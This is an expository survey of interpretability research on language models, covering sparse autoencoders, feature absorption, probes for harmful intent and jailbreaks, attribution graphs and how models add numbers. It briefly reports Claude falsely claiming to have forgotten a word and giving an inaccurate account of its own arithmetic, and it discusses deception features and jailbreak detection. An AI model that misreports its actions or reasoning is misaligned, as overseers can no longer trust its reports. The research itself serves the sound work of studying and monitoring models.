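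These experiments show that later layers respond to the features in ways that fit the features' labels. The test is fair because the team chose the labels from texts where the features were active, then steered on prompts where they were inactive. Like all steering experiments, these don't show what caused an output in ordinary use. Interesting effects usually required strengths outside the range seen in the training data, and at about 100 times the maximum in that data, the model tended to repeat one token endlessly. Templeton and colleagues suspect they needed such high strengths because several related features would be active together in ordinary use.

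Turning a feature off on the original prompt is better evidence of its role there. For the prompt "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", the team removed each active feature in turn and measured how much the preference for "sad" over "happy" fell. Removing a feature for wanting to be alone and one for sadness had the largest effects. Across this prompt and one other, the effect of removing a feature had a correlation of only 0.12 with how active it was, so a list of the most active features is a poor guide to why a model gave its answer. Slope-based estimates like those of attribution patching had a correlation of about 0.81 with the effect of removal.

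The same caution applies to the features for deception and power-seeking that the team found. A model needs to represent lying to understand a novel, so an active deception feature does not show that the model is lying. An SAE at one layer also does not show how earlier features produced later ones, which is why researchers developed transcoders.

### Splitting, absorption and unstable dictionaries

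The features in a dictionary depend partly on its size. A single "San Francisco" feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet corresponded to two features in the 4-million-feature dictionary and eleven in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simpler case in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One feature was active on tokens starting with "l" and another on tokens starting with "L".

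To measure splitting, researchers train a probe on the single feature that best detects a property, then on the best two, and so on. They score each probe by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of actual cases it detects. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts an extra feature as a split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. Splitting does little harm when the pieces are easy to recognize, but it means there may be no single correct set of features.

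A worse problem is what Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. One feature in a Gemma dictionary seemed to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most such tokens but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and a linear probe could detect its first letter. A separate feature for the word "short" was active instead. This feature aligned only about a fifth as closely with the probe's direction as the main feature did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing it greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter. When the team first took out the part of the feature along the probe's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. For this word, the "short" feature had therefore replaced the main feature as the signal for S.

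This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1. Representing them with two separate features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points along the sum of the two directions has length √2, so it incurs a penalty of only 1.41λ and reconstructs the input just as perfectly. The SAE can therefore lower its penalty by folding "starts with S" into "short" and turning the general feature off for that word. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another.

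They found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not solve it. Anyone who used such a feature to detect bias or deception could miss cases without noticing. *SAEBench* (2025) made the first-letter test part of a standard benchmark, and researchers now use it to evaluate new designs, including the one in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

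Two training runs can also produce different dictionaries of the same size, because training starts from random weights and several solutions may have the same loss. For example, texts about San Francisco might differ in topic (food or sights) and district (north or south), with every combination equally common and both differences changing the activation by the same amount. A dictionary with room for two San Francisco features could then have one for food and one for sights, or one for the north and one for the south. Either pair captures one difference and misses the other, so the loss is the same. Templeton and colleagues warned that some of their results on features about AI or dishonesty might have been different if training had grouped the finer concepts another way.

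An SAE can have a low loss without having found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 study, tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65%, but that figure alone is weak evidence of how many of the model's features they contain.

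### Labels broader than the feature

A label can fit every text that activates a feature and still be wrong because it also fits texts that don't. For example, "starts with S" also fits "short", which doesn't activate that feature. "Starts with L" would be too broad for either of the two features that split that letter by case. Reading the strongest examples doesn't reveal such errors, since it only tests whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Testing whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. Templeton and colleagues found this hard to obtain for abstract features, and the Wikipedia sentences were only a basic check. The F1 score of 0.81 for "starts with S" reflects these errors, since it counts missed cases as well as false alarms.

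Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that the usual average of automated scores counts every feature equally. A dictionary could therefore score very well if most of its features detected rare token pairs, even if a few unintelligible features were active all the time and did nearly all the reconstruction. They recommend also weighting each score by how often the feature is active. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes another SAE design, omits automated label scores from its evaluation because other researchers have questioned their reliability.

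### Sparse features against simple probes

In 2025, Smith and colleagues reported testing SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some requests included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a model to comply. Others only looked harmful, such as one that asked for the number of words in a dangerous instruction. The team trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with new jailbreaks and new kinds of harmless requests that looked harmful. They expected SAE features to do well on this second set because a probe on a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns than one that can use the whole activation.

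An ordinary linear probe on the residual stream generalized better than probes on SAE features. It scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the new data. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. Probes on about 20 features fitted them and did well on unseen examples of the same kind, but were clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

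The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. On the new data, this lowered the AUROC by 0.048 for the original SAE and 0.039 for a further-trained one, so both SAEs had discarded relevant information. The sparse probes may also have performed poorly because harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. In that case, even a perfect dictionary would give a poor sparse probe. The experiment could not separate these two explanations.

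*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared SAE probes with other methods in settings where detection is difficult. SAE probes performed best on some datasets, but adding them to the standard methods did not consistently improve results. In a post titled *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that early successes for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they looked for a stronger method to compare them with.

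Defenders of SAEs can reply that detection is the wrong test. To train a probe, researchers must already know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it. An SAE takes a lot of computation to train, but afterwards it provides millions of candidate features, including ones nobody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, and the model falsely claimed to have done so. They noticed a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas among those active just before the answer, and say they might not have predicted it. Strengthening this feature made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget.

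Templeton and colleagues also took seven cases where steering with a feature worked and tried steering with directions built from only one or two examples. These directions worked in two of the seven cases. The features' advantage may disappear when there are thousands of labelled examples, as in the DeepMind test, and the team itself expected that other methods might then do as well or better.

Research on a model trained to play the board game Othello offers evidence both for and against using SAEs. Researchers first probed the model for black and white pieces, but it represented each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent. An SAE would not have assumed that the model represented pieces by color. However, one report that Templeton and colleagues cite found that SAEs recovered only 9 of 180 features of the board in such a model.

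The DeepMind team had one success of this kind. An SAE feature for question marks was among the best at separating the harmless requests from the harmful ones, which showed that only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and similar accidental differences before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probes too. But other researchers had found such flaws without an SAE, by looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

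In a more recent review, Barez and colleagues conclude that many features are much easier to interpret than neurons and that some demonstrably affect behaviour. Both findings are consistent with the DeepMind results, because a feature can be meaningful and influential and still miss many of the cases a detector needs to catch. Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling model failures.

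## Attribution graphs and the completion of an acronym

A language model that reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" should continue with "DAG". The group is fictional, so the model has to build the acronym from the words in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues used this prompt to introduce attribution graphs, which show how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token. They traced the prompt through an 18-layer research model that Anthropic had trained only to predict text. They used a transcoder rather than an SAE, which is a related kind of dictionary.

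### Tracing through an MLP

A typical SAE feature combines very many neurons. If an MLP lies between two such features, the earlier one affects the later one through all these neurons, and the set of active neurons changes from prompt to prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Patching might show that this feature activates some later feature on one prompt, but it would not show whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

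A transcoder avoids the problem by learning to do the MLP's job. Like an SAE, it has a strength fᵢ and a direction dᵢ for each feature, but it takes the MLP's input and tries to produce the MLP's output y. Its loss therefore measures how far its result ŷ is from y:

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Once transcoders have replaced the MLPs, no neurons stand between one feature and the next. Feature i adds fᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, and a feature j in a later layer reads the stream through its encoder weights eⱼ. Leaving aside the model's rescaling of the vector, the direct contribution of i to j at the same token is therefore:

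contribution = fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only fᵢ depends on the prompt. If the dot product is 0.5, a strength of fᵢ = 4 always adds 2 to the input of feature j.

Transcoder features seem about as easy to understand as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features of each kind from a model with 410 million parameters, shuffled them, and judged each by the texts that activated it most. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. They could also interpret some features without example texts, by multiplying a feature's encoder weights by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably detects Polish and similar surnames.

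### Features that write to many layers

Models often keep a concept in use over many layers. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out, a separate dictionary for each layer may then learn the same feature again and again. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

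aᵢ = JumpReLU(eᵢ · x)

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ aᵢ dᵢ(ℓ), summed over all features that read at layer ℓ or earlier

Here aᵢ is the feature's activation, x is the residual stream at the layer where the feature reads, and dᵢ(ℓ) is the direction it writes at layer ℓ. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = Σ ‖y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)‖², summed over layers

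sparsity loss = λ Σ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ), summed over features

In the second loss, ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining all the feature's output directions, and the researchers choose λ and c. The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1. If c‖dᵢ‖ is 1, an activation of 1 adds 0.76λ to the loss, while an activation of 5 adds almost exactly λ. The loss therefore discourages using many features but does little to weaken strong ones. The SAE penalty in the Golden Gate Bridge example grew in proportion to activation, which made features too weak.

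The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features. On average, 88 were active per token, and the reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The team also trained CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The largest had 30 million features, of which 235 were active per token, and its reconstruction error was 21.7%. The description of Haiku was less accurate and more complicated, even with three times as many features.

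### The replacement model

A CLT can replace the original MLPs. In this replacement model, the attention heads work as before, but each layer adds the CLT's reconstruction to the residual stream instead of the MLP's real output. Small errors can build up because errors in earlier layers change the input to later ones.

The replacement for the 18-layer model that used the largest CLT had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To exclude tokens that are too easy to predict, the team included only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens. Even so, a replacement that often gives a different answer is a poor basis for explaining the original's answer to a particular prompt.

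The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the numbers by which it rescales the residual stream, and hold both fixed. At every layer and token position, they also record the difference between the MLP's real output and the CLT's reconstruction, and add it back as a constant. These differences appear in the graph as error nodes.

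On that prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original by construction, so the match is no evidence that the features explain anything. A CLT with no active features would match just as well, because the error nodes would supply the entire output of every MLP. The graph's value as an explanation depends on how much of the computation runs through features, and whether the original model responds to changes as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues call the second property mechanistic faithfulness.

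### A graph with three nodes

An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likeliest next tokens. Each edge is a direct effect of one node on a later one. For an edge from feature s to node t:

edge weight = activation of s × linear weight from s to t

The linear weight is the sum of the contributions from all direct routes from s to t. Some routes stay in the residual stream at one token position, and others pass through attention heads to a later position. With attention and rescaling fixed, every route is linear.

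This example uses invented numbers and a residual stream with two entries. A "Digital" feature has an activation of 4 at the token "Digital". For each unit of activation, it adds (0.6, 0) to the residual stream at layer 1 and (0.2, 0.2) at layer 2, a total of (0.8, 0.2). In layer 3, a head at the last position attends to "Digital" with a weight of 0.5 and copies the residual stream from there, so it adds (0.4, 0.1) to the last position for each unit of the feature's activation. A "say DAG" feature at the last position has encoder weights (2.5, 0) and adds (0.5, 1) for each unit of its own activation. The output vector of the token "DAG" is (1, 1).

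| Edge | Source activation | Linear weight | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Digital" → "say DAG" | 4 | (0.4, 0.1) · (2.5, 0) = 1 | 4 |
| "Digital" → logit of "DAG" | 4 | (0.4, 0.1) · (1, 1) = 0.5 | 2 |
| "say DAG" → logit of "DAG" | 4 | (0.5, 1) · (1, 1) = 1.5 | 6 |

The "say DAG" feature receives an input of 4. If its threshold is 1, its activation is 4 and it adds 6 to the logit. "Digital" adds 2 directly, so the logit is 8. A node's incoming edges always add up exactly to its input before the threshold is applied.

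The threshold limits what the graph can predict. If "Digital" falls from 4 to 2, "say DAG" also falls to 2 and the logit halves to 4, as the edges predict. If "Digital" falls to 0.8, the edges predict a logit of 1.6. But the input to "say DAG" is below the threshold, so the feature turns off and the logit is only 0.4.

### How the 18-layer model arrives at "DAG"

In the real graph, the main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate other features that promote that word's first letter in the right position, such as "say D_" and "say _A", where the underscores stand for other letters. These lead to "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, which raise the logit of "DAG". The word features also affect the logit directly through attention heads, as "Digital" does in the small example.

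Besides getting the initials right, the model has to produce an acronym and account for the N that is already there. The graph includes features for being inside an acronym and for an N at the start of one, and both raise the logit of "DAG". The word "National" has very little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which their graphs do not explain.

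This simple account leaves out most of the graph. With around a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to prune, the researchers calculate how much each one influences the output, directly and through other nodes. They take the absolute value of each edge, so a feature that strongly lowers the logit also counts as important, and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. For each node, they then multiply the edge values along every path to the output and add up the results.

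In the three-node example, 25% of the logit's input comes from "Digital" and 75% from "say DAG", which gets all its input from "Digital". The influence of "say DAG" is therefore 0.75, and the influence of "Digital" is 0.25 + 0.75 × 1 = 1. Counting only direct edges would make "Digital" look less important than "say DAG".

By default, the algorithm keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total influence, then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The cut-off is arbitrary. For a similar prompt about the "International Advanced Security Group", the default left 55 nodes, while a cut-off of 95% left 236.

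Many of the remaining nodes have similar roles. Three features on the token "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter matters here, and all three have positive edges to the same later features. The team grouped such features by hand into supernodes, which is often necessary because features can be narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. For example, the team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them.

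Grouping features relies on judgement. The researchers tried clustering them automatically, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They also did not measure how much of the output their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams often omit parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features representing "this is a math problem" when the model adds two numbers.

### Testing the graph by steering

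An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on the original model. For each supernode in the acronym graph, they flipped the sign of every feature's activation and measured the effect on the other supernodes and the output. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened "say DA_", which is consistent with both letters feeding into it.

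Suppose a cross-layer feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and its output at layer 3 represents the original MLP's response to its output at layer 2. If researchers steered the feature by changing both outputs while the model also responded normally, they would count the same effect twice. To avoid this, they calculate the changed MLP outputs in advance for a range of layers, fix them at those values, and let only the later layers respond.

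Some of the predicted effects are nearly certain to appear. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next is the linear weight that the researchers have already calculated. The fact that suppressing "Digital" weakens "say D_" is therefore only weak evidence for the graph. Effects further along the path are more informative. One such test used the fact that "Analytics" acts on the output mostly through features in layer 13 and later. If the graph is right, the effect of suppressing "Analytics" should shrink as the fixed range extends into those layers, because the features there can no longer pass on the change.

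The researchers had some freedom in these tests because, for each supernode, they reported the range of layers with the largest effect on the output. Setting "say _A" to its negative barely changed the logit, and an effect appeared only at five times that strength. They attribute this partly to the supernode's size (one feature, compared with six in "say D_") and partly to its indirect influence on the output.

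Steering can also show that two paths are independent. The model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. In the graph, features for "sport" raise the logits of several sports, while features for Michael Jordan raise the logit of basketball and lower that of football. Suppressing either group greatly affected the answer but had much less effect on the other group, so the paths seem to run in parallel.

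For a broader test, the team removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature on the second. This makes the graphs a good source of hypotheses, though their predictions are much less reliable many layers after the removed feature.

### Connections beyond a single prompt

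Dunefsky and colleagues wanted transcoders to reveal connections that hold for every input. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the part of the linear weight between two features that stays within one token position is the same on every prompt, so researchers could in principle map all such connections once instead of drawing a new graph for each prompt.

All the features share one residual stream, so almost every pair has some connection. If two features are never active together, their connection has no effect in practice, but it can still be strong. Ameisen and colleagues looked at the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games and found that many led to features with no clear relation to games. In a sample of 1,000 features, a significant proportion of even the strongest positive connections joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens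 of text.

Weighting each connection by how often and how strongly its two features are active together made many more of the game feature's connections understandable. But this method is bad at finding inhibition. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together, so the method discards an important connection.

### Shorter paths

Ameisen and colleagues also built graphs from per-layer transcoders, in which each feature writes only to its own layer. These graphs had longer paths than the CLT graphs. For a prompt about capital cities, the average path from a token to the output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, all of which the CLT represented with features in layer 1.

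Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features instead of errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt's tokens. If a quarter of the input to "say DAG" in the small example came from an error node, 0.75 × 0.25, or 19%, of the influence on the logit would start there. The replacement score would then be 0.81, if "Digital" had no errors in its input. The completeness score is the average share of each node's immediate inputs that does not come from errors, with more weight on influential nodes. It gives partial credit to paths that start at an error but then pass through features.

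Two graphs for a prompt from a patent text had nearly equal completeness scores, 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the per-layer transcoders, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Path length can explain the gap in replacement scores. If errors supply a fifth of the input at every step, 64% of the influence remains after two steps but only 41% after four. These are single examples, but the team found the same advantage for CLTs on average over a larger set of prompts.

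A short path is easier to read, but the original model may have used a longer one. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which features for the city and the country reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph did not show this reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way too, the CLT's account is unfaithful. But some repetition may only preserve earlier information. The residual stream grows larger from layer to layer in many models, so a model has to keep amplifying old information to stop new information from drowning it out. Replacing seven steps of this amplification with one would lose little.

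The team's perturbation tests did not settle whether cross-layer or per-layer transcoders are more faithful. Both predicted the direction of changes in the original model about equally well. Per-layer transcoders predicted the size of the changes better one layer after the intervention, but their errors then grew slightly faster. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that the two perform very similarly when they replace the MLPs in an image model. Both did well in late layers and poorly when they replaced every layer for all parts of the image.

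CLTs also need more parameters, because each feature has a separate output direction for every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT on one H100 GPU would take about 210 hours with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,844 hours with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B. They found that CLTs did at least as well as per-layer transcoders given the same training compute, since a CLT needs fewer features in total, but they expected per-layer transcoders to produce useful graphs too.

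### Public tools

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free software library for making attribution graphs. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it in the company's fellowship programme. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, hosts an interface where users can generate graphs for their own prompts, label them and share them. Users can also change a feature's value to see how the output changes. The first supported models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. The Gemma graphs used per-layer transcoders that Google had already published.

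Researchers have since adapted the method to other systems. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the library to Gemma 3 models that read both images and text, where a graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on one H100. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders for a model that generates images, where errors can build up over generation steps as well as layers. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training CLTs and building graphs from them.

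### Letting language models label the graphs

The software draws a graph in minutes, but fully annotating one can take a researcher one or two hours. In 2026, two teams used language models to do the annotation.

Arora and colleagues' system, ADAG, uses a set of prompts to calculate how much each input token contributed to a unit's activation and how much the unit contributed to each candidate next token. It then groups units that are similar in both respects. This approach can capture a unit's dependence on much earlier words and its effects on much later tokens, which labels based on the texts that activate the unit most can miss. One language model generates a label for each group. Another predicts the group's contributions from the label alone, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

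One test of the labels used eight groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that researchers had grouped by hand for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When describing the inputs that activate each group, the automatic labels scored 0.77 on average and a human expert's labels scored 0.78. When describing the groups' effects on the output, they scored 0.81 and 0.65 respectively. The comparison somewhat favours the automatic labels, because the system generated 20 candidates each time and kept the highest-scoring one.

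The team then ran the process automatically on similar questions, choosing only the number of groups by hand. Removing most groups had little effect on the answer to the Dallas question. Removing the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, which fits the label.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried a simpler approach on Gemma 2 2B. They had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, describe each feature from five texts that activated it and from the tokens it promoted or suppressed. GPT-5 mini then sorted the descriptions into groups. It proposed groups for the 50 most influential features, assigned the rest in batches, and then merged or removed groups. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features.

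Patel and colleagues compared these automatic groups with human-made ones by giving a language model a group's description and ten feature descriptions, and asking which feature belonged to the group. The model was right 67% of the time for human-made groups and 81% for automatic groups of similar size, where chance is 10%. It did equally well on both when asked to pick out the texts that activated a group's features. For 97 of 100 questions about capitals, the system found a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and strengthening it made the answer more likely.

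Labels that take little effort to produce also make it possible to search many graphs for interesting ones. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model select ten, and found two of those worth reporting. In one, the model continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active although the prompt mentions no water, and the model's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers take this as a sign of planning, but the river features might instead be active because highways often follow rivers.

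The system failed on arithmetic. Earlier research had found separate features for the last digit of a sum and for its approximate size. Patel and colleagues ran about 200 addition problems and got 1,885 groups, but only 12 were named after a step in the calculation. About two-thirds were named after symbols in the prompt, such as "plus sign". Yet groups from a sample of these graphs scored 87% on the test of matching features to groups, higher than the groups made by humans scored on other prompts. The score shows that the features in a group resemble one another, but a set of "plus sign" features does not explain how the model adds.

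## Working with quantities by adding 36 and 59 and counting characters in a line

Automatic labelling produced "plus sign" groups but did not explain how a model adds. Ameisen and colleagues learned more by manually tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Addition suits this work because researchers can check a feature on every problem of a given kind instead of guessing its meaning from a sample of texts. The team recorded each feature's activation at the equals sign for all 10,000 problems a+b with a and b from 0 to 99, then plotted the activations with a on one axis and b on the other. A feature for the size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for a pair of last digits appears as a regular grid of dots.

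### From two numbers to 95

The attribution graph contains one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, label the main steps roughly as follows:

| Step | Last digit | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out a number to add | "add something ending in 9" | "add something near 57" |
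| Combine the two numbers | "ending in 6 + ending in 9" | "near 36 + near 60" |
| Describe the sum | "ends in 5" | "near 92" |

Another path, of moderate precision, helps estimate the size of the sum. The paths then meet in features for sums ending in 95, which raise the logit of "95". The estimate of 92 is close enough, because 95 is the only number between 86 and 104 that ends in 5.

The features in the middle row are called lookup-table features because they work like entries in a memorized addition table. They seem like a detour, since a feature could in principle read both numbers and respond directly to their sum. But a single layer of features cannot do this. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a contribution p from the first number plus a contribution q from the second (and a constant, which makes no difference here). For any such feature:

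input(1+4) + input(2+3) = p(1) + q(4) + p(2) + q(3) = input(1+3) + input(2+4)

If 1+4 and 2+3 both exceed the threshold, then 1+3 and 2+4 cannot both fall below it.

A feature adds up its inputs before applying a nonlinear function, so one that is active for 1+4 and 2+3 must also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. It therefore can't be a feature for "sum is 5". Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint, and it applies to the model's own neurons for the same reason. A lookup-table feature gets around the constraint by being narrow, with a threshold that can be so high that only a 6 and a 9 together exceed it. A feature in a later layer can then respond to "ends in 5" by adding up the lookup-table features for 6+9, 7+8 and the other digit pairs that give a 5.

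### Suppressing the 6 and the 9

To test the graph, the team flipped the sign of one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing the features for a final 6 or a final 9 weakened the whole last-digit path but left "near 92" mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the numbers' approximate size weakened "near 92" but left the last-digit path mostly intact. This is good evidence that the paths are separate.

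With the "6" features suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself (9 + 9 = 18). By the same logic, suppressing the "9" features should give 92 (6 + 6 = 12), but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise caution about such interpretations. In both cases the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, as the graph predicts, but the graph does not explain why the new last digits were 8 and 1. One possible reason is that the features' signs were flipped instead of the features being removed, and the model never has to add with a negative "6" in ordinary use.

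Lindsey and colleagues ran a cleaner test on text that contains no explicit sum. They noticed that the feature for 6 + 9 was also active in academic citations, for example just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. The 6 + 9 feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period of 38 or 39 minutes began at minute 6 and the model predicted an end at minute 45.

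The result of a lookup can also serve as an intermediate step. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 promoted "9" as an answer. But they also combined with features for the type of expression to activate a path that used the 9 to reach the correct answer, 27.

Using the 10,000 problems, the team also found that the circuit extends beyond this one sum. To filter out meaningless connections, they kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the problems, and most of the remaining connections made sense. Features for one number fed lookup-table features, which fed features for the sum. Some lookup-table features also affected the output directly, such as the 6 + 9 feature, which promoted numbers ending in 5. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last few layers.

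### A bag of heuristics or a clock

Other researchers had reached a similar conclusion by studying neurons. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four open models, including GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to do most of the arithmetic. Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of numbers in that range. On "226 − 68 =", it slightly raised the logit of 158, as did many other neurons that responded to other properties of the problem. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics", as opposed to an algorithm or memorized answers.

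Their automatic procedure assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. Removing all neurons of one type reduced accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The remaining accuracy is consistent with many rules contributing to each answer, although some neurons also failed to respond to all the problems their rule covers. The researchers found more relevant neurons for problems the model got wrong, not fewer as they had expected, but together these neurons promoted the right answer slightly less strongly. The researchers defined the types of rule by looking at plots, so the classification may reflect what people find easy to recognize.

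Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. In GPT-J and two other models, they found that a number's activation is close to a combination of a straight line and four circles, on which the number goes once around every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. They call this shape a generalized helix. On a circle with period T, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × a/T. To add two numbers, a model can add their angles, like turning the hand of a clock:

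| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | last digit 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The circle with period 100 would be enough if the model could read angles exactly. But 95 and 96 are only 3.6° apart on that circle, compared with 36° on the circle with period 10. When the angles are somewhat noisy, the period-100 circle gives the approximate size and the period-10 circle gives the last digit.

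Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by patching. They ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number, then replaced that number's activation with either the original number's real activation or a reconstruction of it from the helix's line and circles. The real activation raised the logit of the original answer by up to 8.34, the reconstruction by up to 7.21, and a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions by up to 6.13. The fit was worse for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the helix is probably only part of how the model represents numbers.

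They found that attention heads bring the two numbers to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn that helix into an answer. They could not determine exactly how the MLPs build the helix, but they suspect the model uses trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

The two accounts mostly describe the same thing at different levels. A neuron that reads the period-10 circle and has a threshold will be active for some last digits and inactive for others, which is one of the rules in the bag. Ameisen and colleagues see their own features as precise and imprecise versions of the clock method. Lookup-table features might supply the missing step, since the sum's position on a circle is not the sum of separate contributions from each number, but nobody has shown this in GPT-J.

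Researchers disagree over whether this amounts to an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues consider periodic features only part of the mechanism, and Ameisen and colleagues found features in Haiku that do not fit the circles, such as one for results that start with 9. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves say that the clock could be one of several methods. The evidence favours a collection of partial methods, many of them periodic, over a single procedure.

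### The model's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36+59 in one word, and then how it got the answer. It described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens to get 95. The attribution graph for the same conversation contained the same features as before, with one path computing the sum's approximate size and another its last digit. The explanation is partly right, since the model does use a memorized result for 6 + 9, but the graph shows that it gets the tens digit from an estimate of the whole sum.

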